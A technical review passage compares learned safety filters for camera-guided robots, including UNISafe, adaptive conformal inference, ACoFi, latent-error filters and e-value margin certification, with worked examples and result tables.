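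For the hardware test, Seo and colleagues trained the filter on 720 runs with a real Jenga tower: 480 successes, 90 failures and 150 random movements that did not touch the tower. A person steered the arm with a virtual-reality controller. They report that UNISafe let the operator tilt and pull blocks freely but intervened when a movement threatened the tower. They give no success rates for this test.

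The 8% and 82% come from a separate test in which the arm replayed movements that had previously toppled the tower. UNISafe intervened in 19% of the steps and LatentSafe in 8%, even though Seo and colleagues had given LatentSafe a stricter value threshold to make the comparison fair. With only 50 replays, the percentages are imprecise, but the gap is too large to be chance. The test does not measure how much the filters reduce task success, because every replayed movement had originally failed and a filter that held the arm still would have had a perfect score. The blocks were also always in roughly the same arrangement, and Seo and colleagues say that the model cannot reliably filter movements when the arrangement is entirely different.

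### Harmless actions that look unfamiliar

Seo and colleagues answer the objection that an unfamiliar action may be harmless by noting that UNISafe responds to unreliable predictions, and that a new appearance does not necessarily make a prediction unreliable. When they changed the colour of the target block, the uncertainty stayed below the threshold, so the filter did not stop the robot because of the colour. It still blocked an unsafe push by the operator.

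With larger visual changes, even the fallback action had an uncertain outcome. For this case, Seo and colleagues add a rule that the robot halts and asks for human help. The rule is necessary because UNISafe assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no visual distractions appear later. Seo and colleagues illustrate these cases with a few scenes and do not report how often the robot halted unnecessarily.

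Their own car experiment supports the objection. The car could avoid the round obstacle by driving out of the image, which was safe but completely unfamiliar. To stop the filter from penalising this, they tracked the car's true position during training and switched off the uncertainty penalty when the car was outside the image. A robot that has only camera images could not use this fix.

In independent tests, Cao and Bansal (2026, *When World Models Lie*) also found UNISafe too cautious. Their simulated arm had to place a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. When they changed the time step or delayed the images, UNISafe had the lowest failure rate of all the filters, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar and stalled. They suspect that the ensemble's predictions disagree more often in complex tasks with many contacts. They tested UNISafe as a competitor to their own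 method, so a version tuned for this task might have stalled less.

### Information that the latent state leaves out

A latent filter can also reject harmless actions even if it has no uncertainty term. If a safe scene and a dangerous one have the same latent state, the filter must treat them alike, so a filter that rarely accepts hazards will reject the action in both.

Mootz and colleagues measure this effect by grouping similar latent states and actions into cells. They define the overlap as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains a hazard. A filter that makes one decision per cell can reject a hazard only by rejecting the whole cell, so to accept no recorded hazard, it must reject at least that share of safe actions. A trained classifier can make finer distinctions within a cell, so it may reject fewer safe actions.

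In the maze, they compared three ways of using the safety labels, each calibrated to accept at most 2% of hazards. They also built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the position of the block, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other:

| Use of the safety labels | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Pairs told apart | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on a finished world model | 96–97% | 30% | 0% | 39% |
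| Part of the world model's training | 94–96% | 32% | 10% | 32% |
| Separate encoder for safety | 44–46% | 16% | 86% | 72% |

The planner without a filter also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all its runs ended in a contact. The separate encoder therefore prevented most contacts without reducing the share of goals reached. UNISafe includes the failure labels in the world model's training, so some of its caution may have the same cause. This is uncertain because the results come from one maze and one world model. UNISafe's world model also learns to reconstruct images, which may preserve more of the scene.

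Another way to get a better latent state is to start from a vision model trained on a large collection of images. Tabbara, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models*, tested such models in filters based on a safety value function. They either froze the vision model or fine-tuned it while training the filter, and they compared both with a network trained from scratch. DINO-CLS, which summarises an image in one short vector, gave the most consistent results. Each cell shows the average number of unsafe states per run, followed by the share of runs that reached the goal:

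| Task | No filter | From scratch | DINO-CLS, frozen | DINO-CLS, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid placing an apple in a bowl | 4.98 / 36% | 2.82 / 2% | 1.28 / 34% | 0.42 / 44% |
| Car seen from above, two obstacles | 8.18 / 98% | 5.96 / 98% | 4.96 / 98% | 0.60 / 98% |
| Car with its own camera, several hazards | 61.06 / 100% | 36.04 / 28% | 48.62 / 44% | 30.68 / 26% |

Fine-tuning reduced violations in 16 of 18 comparisons across all the vision models. Frozen models were often no better than networks trained for the task. In the hardest driving task, the fine-tuned filters usually prevented about half of the violations or fewer, and they kept the car from reaching its goal in roughly three-quarters of runs or more. Models that classified failures well did not always make good filters. The version of DINO that keeps a separate vector for every image patch was a good classifier,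 but its fine-tuned filter had more violations than the one using DINO-CLS in all three tasks.

Fine-tuning changes the latent states, so a world model trained on the old ones no longer fits. Tabbara and colleagues avoided retraining the world model by letting the value network rate actions directly, without predicting the next state. UNISafe needs those predictions to measure uncertainty, so engineers would have to retrain both its world model and its ensemble. Tabbara and colleagues tested their filters in the environments that supplied the training data, so their results do not show whether pre-trained models help with unfamiliar images.

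### Errors on which the networks agree

The networks in UNISafe's ensemble can also agree on a wrong prediction. Cao and Bansal trained a world model on 1,500 drives of a simulated car and then added a slippery region where the car moved 1.5 times as fast. The uncertainty score was no higher inside the region than outside it, and it stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. Seo and colleagues had ruled out unknown disturbances of this kind in their assumptions.

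The same thing happened on a real arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the arm jerked the dustpan, UNISafe flagged the action as unfamiliar and prevented many of the failures. When Cao and Bansal instead delayed the camera images by ten steps, its performance dropped substantially. In one run they plot, the score stayed below the threshold although the predictions were wrong. They suggest that the delayed images still looked like ordinary training data.

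Disagreement can also miss errors that build up over long predictions. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found that in the type of latent model UNISafe uses, ensemble disagreement reflects uncertainty about individual steps but not the accumulated error. The predicted states tend to drift towards well-known regions, where the networks agree again even as the prediction moves further from reality. For the arm, UNISafe learns its value function from predictions of up to 30 steps. It can penalise a sudden jump like the one out of the purple region if the networks disagree about that step, but a gradual drift might never raise their disagreement above the threshold.

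Cao and Bansal's filter measures the gap between the predicted latent state and the one inferred from the next image. This gap rose sharply when the car entered the slippery region.

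## Correcting the margin from errors observed during operation

Cao and Bansal's filter becomes more cautious when the world model's prediction disagrees with the next camera image. It sets its margin by adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which enlarges the margin after every error the margin failed to cover and shrinks it slightly after every error it covered. This keeps the average miss rate close to a chosen target under any change in conditions, but it does not limit the risk at a particular moment. ACI also requires the robot to find out how large its last error was. A robot rarely learns its true state, so it has to judge its predictions by later images, and it cannot detect an error if the network misreads all of those images in the same way.

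### A margin that grows after every miss

ATOM-CBF computes its margin from the current measurement and never checks whether the margin was large enough. Split conformal prediction, which set the race car's margin, does not check either and uses the same miss rate α throughout. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace it with a rate α_t that changes at every step. The margin at step t is the (1 − α_t) quantile of the errors recorded so far. When the true value becomes known, err_t is 1 if the new error exceeded the margin and 0 if it did not. The rule is then

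α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where α is the target and γ is a step size. With a target of 5% and γ = 0.01, each miss lowers α_t by 0.95 percentage points and each covered error raises it by 0.05 points, so it takes 19 covered errors to cancel one miss. If α_t falls below zero, the margin becomes infinite.

Suppose the car from the earlier sections has 99 recorded errors of a few centimetres, meets an obstacle whose distance the network overestimates by 2 m, and receives the true distance after each image. The first three errors exceed the margin. By then α_t has dropped to 2.15% and three of the 102 recorded errors are 2 m, so the margin jumps to 2 m. At 15 images per second, this takes 0.2 seconds.

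The long-run guarantee follows from adding up the updates. After T steps,

average miss rate − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1})/(γT).

The rate α_t can never fall below −γ, because a negative α_t makes the margin infinite, an infinite margin cannot miss, and α_t then rises again. For the opposite reason it can never exceed 1 + γ. The numerator therefore stays bounded while the denominator grows, and Gibbs and Candès obtain

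|average miss rate − α| ≤ (max{α_1, 1 − α_1} + γ)/(γT).

This argument doesn't depend on where the errors come from, so the bound holds under any shift, however large or sudden. If both the target and the starting rate are 5% and γ = 0.01, the bound is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 steps and about 1 point after 10,000.

These figures overstate how far the average miss rate can exceed the target, because they cover deviations in both directions and the large ones can only be on the cautious side. The average exceeds the target only if α_t ends below its starting value, and α_t can fall by no more than α_1 + γ, or 6 percentage points. The excess is therefore at most six misses over a run of any length, which is 0.6 percentage points after 1,000 steps and 0.06 after 10,000.

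Gibbs and Candès tested the rule by predicting the daily volatility of stock prices with a target coverage of 90%. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, coverage during the 2008 financial crisis strayed far from the target with a fixed miss rate but stayed near it with the adaptive rate. They examined 12 stocks and report that the adaptive rate did well on all of them, and they show four on which the fixed rate clearly failed. Stock prices are an unusually easy setting for this method because the correct answer becomes available every day.

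### What an average miss rate permits

*Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes this guarantee as weaker than the usual conformal one because coverage holds only on average over the data stream. This difference is serious for a safety filter.

If the car first drives past familiar walls for a minute, with the network off by a steady 2 cm, none of the 900 errors exceeds the margin, so α_t climbs from 5% to 50% and the margin shrinks. When the car meets the obstacle with the 2 m error, the margin now takes 48 misses, or 3.2 seconds, to reach 2 m. In the first example of the car and the wall, a 2 m overestimate caused a crash within 1.4 seconds. Yet the miss rate over the whole drive would be 48 out of 948, or 5.1%, close to the 5% target.

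A larger step size γ shortens the delay but makes the margin swing more. Gibbs and Candès used γ = 0.005 and noted that a large γ can make the method alternate between very wide and very narrow predictions.

The rule can also reach its target without giving the filter a usable margin. If every new error is larger than all the earlier ones, no finite margin taken from the record is sufficient. After six misses, α_t is negative and the margin is infinite. The margin then stays infinite for long stretches, usually 19 steps, separated by single steps on which it is finite but too small, so the miss rate averages 5%.

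The update also depends only on whether the margin missed, not on the consequences. *Cost-Aware Adaptive Conformal Inference for Runtime Assurance in Dynamic Environments* (Wu, Ong et al., 2026) calls this severity-blindness and replaces err_t with err_t·(1 + βc), where c measures the severity of the safety violation from 0 to 1 and β is a weight. A miss that leads to a serious violation then lowers α_t much more than a harmless one. In the long run, the violation rate stays below α and the average severity below α/β, if the controller can always find an input that satisfies its constraint. In a simulation of a car climbing a hill, with a target of 10%, ordinary ACI violated the constraint in 5.98% of steps and the new rule in 1.53%. But the rule can respond to a violation only after it happens, and the controller must observe the true state to know c.

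### A threshold for switching to the safe policy

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies ACI to a filter that, like UNISafe, has a learned safety value function V and a fallback policy. A network Q(z, a) estimates the safety value of taking action a in latent state z. An ordinary filter of this type switches to the fallback policy at a fixed threshold ε, but the paper's method, Adaptive Conformal Filtering (ACoFi), adjusts the threshold according to how much Q has recently overestimated safety.

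After each action, the next image gives a new latent state z_{t+1}, from which the filter computes what the estimate should have been. Leaving out a discount factor of 0.98, this is

R_t = min{ ℓ(z_t), V(z_{t+1}) },

the right side of the Bellman equation from the Jenga section. The error is Q(z_t, a_t) − R_t if that is positive, and zero otherwise, since an estimate that was too pessimistic does no harm. The filter takes the (1 − α_t) quantile of these errors, q_t, and raises the threshold to ε + q_t. If Q was 0.8 and R_t turns out to be 0.5, for example, the error is 0.3. With ε = 0.1 and q_t = 0.3, the next nominal action needs a value of at least 0.4. After many misses q_t becomes infinite, and the fallback policy takes over regardless of Q.

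In the main test, a simulated car seen from above had to reach a goal five times while avoiding two obstacles. Its world model and value function came from drives at constant speed with exact steering. Huriot and colleagues then varied the speed at random by up to 100%, the steering by up to the full turning rate, or both. Each filter had 16 runs of about 600 steps per condition, with a target miss rate of 20%. Each cell gives the average number of unsafe steps per run, followed by the number of steps under the fallback policy:

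| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 15.0 / – | 1.2 / 10.2 | 0.0 / 22.3 |
| Varying speed | 15.2 / – | 3.8 / 13.9 | 2.0 / 22.2 |
| Varying steering | 19.9 / – | 4.8 / 18.4 | 1.7 / 25.7 |
| Both | 17.8 / – | 3.4 / 18.2 | 2.4 / 25.7 |

Despite the extra caution, the car reached all its goals in every run. On a harder task, with more obstacles and a view from the simulated car, ACoFi had 36.0 unsafe steps per 1,000 and the fixed threshold had 140.1, though both used the fallback policy about equally often. The car reached only about 1.2 goals per run with either filter, compared with 5.9 without one.

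These figures count a step as unsafe if the learned value V is too low, whether or not the car hit anything, so if V is wrong in unfamiliar conditions, the count is wrong as well. The guarantee, which Huriot and colleagues call soft, also depends on V. It limits nominal actions that lead to a learned value below ε to at most a share α of all steps in the long run. Because α is a share of all steps, the rate among the nominal controller's own actions can be higher. On the harder task at α = 20%, the nominal controller was in charge for only 58% of the steps, so more than a third of its actions could lead to such a state without violating the guarantee. The simulator also supplied ℓ, the true distance to the nearest obstacle, which a robot with only a camera would have to learn too.

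Cao and Bansal found a case in their slippery region where the feedback failed. ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps, and the car crashed. The value function had been learned from a world model that did not represent the slippery region, and it rated each new state as at least as safe as expected. ACoFi computes its error from two outputs of the same value function, so the error can be zero when both outputs are wrong.

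### The worst latent state near the prediction

Cao and Bansal therefore take their error from the world model instead of the value function. Let ẑ_t be the latent state that the world model predicted for step t, and z_t the one that the encoder infers when the image arrives. The error is

e_t = ‖z_t − ẑ_t‖.

ACI turns the recorded errors into a radius q_{t+1} for the next step. The filter then looks for the least safe latent state within that radius of the next prediction,

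V̄ = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ_{t+1}‖ ≤ min(q_{t+1}, q_max),

and switches to the fallback policy if V̄ is below a threshold. For the car and the wall, this amounts to subtracting the radius from the predicted distance, much as a measurement-robust CBF subtracts its margin. In a latent space nobody knows in advance which direction is dangerous, so the filter searches for it by following the slope of V downhill. Such a search can settle in a local minimum and miss the worst state. It also takes time: a step took about 40 milliseconds on a fast graphics card, compared with 17 or 18 for the other filters, though that was still quick enough for a robot arm running at 15 steps per second.

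The cap q_max is necessary because most points far from the prediction do not correspond to any physical scene, and a search over all of them would almost always find something dangerous. Cao and Bansal set q_max by applying the conformal rule to whole calibration runs. ACI's bound holds under any shift because the radius becomes infinite after enough misses and then covers every error. The cap removes this property, so errors larger than q_max can go uncovered indefinitely.

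Their theorem therefore assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. Under the theorem, with the hardware test's settings, there is at least a 75% probability that the error exceeds the radius in no more than 45% of steps, plus a term that shrinks as the run gets longer. In the simulation, the figures are 95% and 30%. The theorem guarantees only coverage in the latent space, not freedom from collisions. Cao and Bansal write that their method is reactive and has no formal safety guarantee, and that the filter's interventions may break the exchangeability assumption.

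The experiments support the method better than the theorem does. In the slippery region, the rising error triggered the fallback policy in time to steer the car away from the obstacle. In the simulated task with the globe and the vase, the filter had the fewest failures under normal conditions. With changed time steps or delayed images, it had the highest success rate of all the filters and far fewer failures than ACoFi. However, more runs ended unfinished because the nominal controller had never learned to resume the task after an intervention.

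The hardware test with the tomato consisted of 480 replays of recorded throws, and half of the replays used throws that had originally failed. When the arm jerked the dustpan, the new filter and UNISafe prevented many of the failures, and ACoFi prevented few. With delayed images, the best competing filter prevented only half as many failures as the new one. These differences were large. Small ones would mean little, because each combination of filter and condition had only 20 originally failed throws.

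### A camera that agrees with itself

ACI assumes that the true value becomes known after each step. Cao and Bansal's filter uses the encoder's output for the next image in place of the true value, so it measures the disagreement between two networks. Whether this disagreement reveals a perception error depends on how the error changes as the robot moves.

Suppose fog makes the network add 2 m to every distance. The car is 3 m from the wall, so the estimate is 5 m. The car drives towards the wall at 4 m/s for 0.1 s, and the model predicts a new estimate of 4.6 m. The true distance is now 2.6 m, so the network's new estimate is also 4.6 m. Because the prediction matches the observation exactly, ACI narrows the margin, and the car continues towards the wall.

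The low wall from the first section gives a different result. There the estimate is always five thirds of the true distance, so at 2.6 m the network outputs 4.33 m instead of the predicted 4.6 m. In the estimates, the wall approaches faster than predicted, which no uncertainty score computed from a single image could have revealed. The discrepancy is only 27 cm, though, while the estimate is wrong by 1.73 m, so a margin of 27 cm would not prevent the violation. To use this evidence properly, the filter would have to infer which wall height explains the discrepancy, which a radius drawn from past discrepancies does not do. The discrepancy also disappears if the car stands still.

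The delayed images in the tomato test produced a detectable error because the arm kept moving while the images lagged behind, so the images contradicted its commands. A constant offset does not cause this contradiction. The encoder in Cao and Bansal's world model receives both the image and the predicted latent state. This could pull its output towards the prediction and make the error look smaller than it is, though they do not test for that.

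A robot can get more independent evidence from extra sensors. Cosner, Jimenez Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Online Learning for Safety-Critical Control using Stereo Vision*, mounted three evenly spaced cameras in a row on a four-legged robot. Stereo vision finds the same point in two images and measures its disparity, the number of pixels by which it has shifted. Nearer points have larger disparities. The disparity between the outer two cameras must equal the sum of the disparities between neighbours. If the neighbouring pairs give 12 and 13 pixels, the outer pair should give 25. If it gives 31, at least one match is wrong, and the robot can detect this without knowing the true distance. If 25 pixels correspond to 3 m, a reading of 31 would reduce the estimated distance to 2.4 m.

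A network learns from these discrepancies which kinds of image region tend to produce errors, and it keeps learning while the robot walks. The filter uses the predicted errors in a robust CBF condition. In the tests, the robot had to stay on one side of a line. With a standard CBF filter, it crossed the line. With a network trained only beforehand, it stayed safe but stopped too early. When the network also learned during operation, the robot stayed safe and was less cautious. This is the only method in this section that learns a perception error directly from the sensors, without a world model.

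The error estimate still depends on the cameras producing different errors. In front of a large mirror, all three would place the reflected room at the same distance behind the glass, the disparities would be consistent with one another, and the estimated error would be zero. Cosner and colleagues also assume that nothing in the scene moves and that every relevant obstacle is in view.

Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, feed the conformal quantile directly to the controller. The quantile is used either to switch between policies, such as a fast one and a safe one, or as an extra input to a policy trained by reinforcement learning. They tested this in simulated driving and on a physical four-legged robot, and report better results than five other methods. Because the quantile summarises a score, this method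 would also miss a shift that leaves that score unchanged.

### Certifying a smaller margin with e-values

*Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2026) aims for a guarantee that holds at every step instead of on average. The robot starts with a large margin known to be safe and moves to a smaller one only when it has collected enough evidence.

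An e-value measures evidence against a hypothesis. It is a non-negative number computed from data, and its expected value is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true. A large e-value is therefore unlikely if the hypothesis is true. For example, the probability of an e-value of 20 or more is then at most 1 in 20.

Here the hypothesis is that a proposed margin is too small, meaning that the error has at least a 10% chance of exceeding it at every step. In an example from Trakas and colleagues, the evidence starts at 1. After each step, the robot multiplies it by 1.05 if the error stayed within the margin and by 0.55 if it did not. If the chance of exceeding the margin is exactly 10%, the average factor is 0.9 × 1.05 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 1, so the evidence has no tendency to grow. If the chance is higher, the evidence tends to shrink. The robot accepts the margin when the evidence reaches 20, which takes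 62 steps within the margin if there are no exceedances, or 74 if there is one.

An ordinary statistical test loses its validity if someone checks it after every step and stops as soon as the result looks good, because each check is another chance of a false alarm. For e-values multiplied in this way, Ville's inequality limits the probability that the evidence ever reaches 20 to 5%. The robot can therefore check the evidence after every step and stop at any time. The steps need not be independent or exchangeable either, so the test remains valid even if the controller influences its own errors. The shift budget of Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues addressed this influence with much larger sets of calibration runs.

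A certificate only shows that the risk was below the limit at some time during the test. To use the margin now, the robot needs a bound on how much the risk can have risen since then. Trakas and colleagues assume known constants that bound this increase in terms of the change in state and input, and a known bound on how fast the disturbances can change. If the possible increase is too large, the robot returns to the original margin. They also assume that this fallback margin always covers the error and leaves the filter a solution, and that the robot observes its state exactly. Under these assumptions, the risk stays within the limit at every step of the run with probability at least 1 − δ.

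In a simulated maze, a wheeled robot with random disturbances had a risk limit of 30% per step, and δ was 20%. Each method had 200 runs:

| Margin | Average size, as a share of the fallback margin | Steps violating the barrier condition | Runs in which the risk ever exceeded 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback margin throughout | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| ACI | 22% | 15.8% | 99.5% |
| E-values, simple risk bounds | 97% | 0.1% | 0% |
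| E-values, detailed risk bounds | 52% | 7.4% | 0% |

The 30% target for ACI applies to the average share of steps in which the error exceeds the margin, so the risk at a single step can be higher. The risk rose above the limit at some point in nearly every run with ACI, but never with the e-value method. The e-value method saved time over the fallback margin only when it replaced the simple bounds with detailed ones derived from the shape of the obstacles and the form of the disturbances. With the detailed bounds, the robot finished in 51.3 seconds on average, compared with 54.4 for the fallback margin.

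A risk limit of 30% per step is also very loose. Trakas and colleagues derive a bound on the probability of leaving the safe set during a whole run. With these settings, the bound reaches 100% just five steps after the first possible certificate, so it gives no useful guarantee for a complete trip through the maze.

The weakest assumption for a robot that relies on a camera is that it observes its state. The evidence for the margin comes from comparing the predicted value of h with the value at the next step. If both values come from a network that adds 2 m to every distance, they agree, and the comparison does not reveal the error. After 62 such foggy images, the test in the example would certify a margin of zero. A sudden fog bank also violates the assumed bound on how fast conditions change, unless engineers make that bound so large that no certificate is usable.
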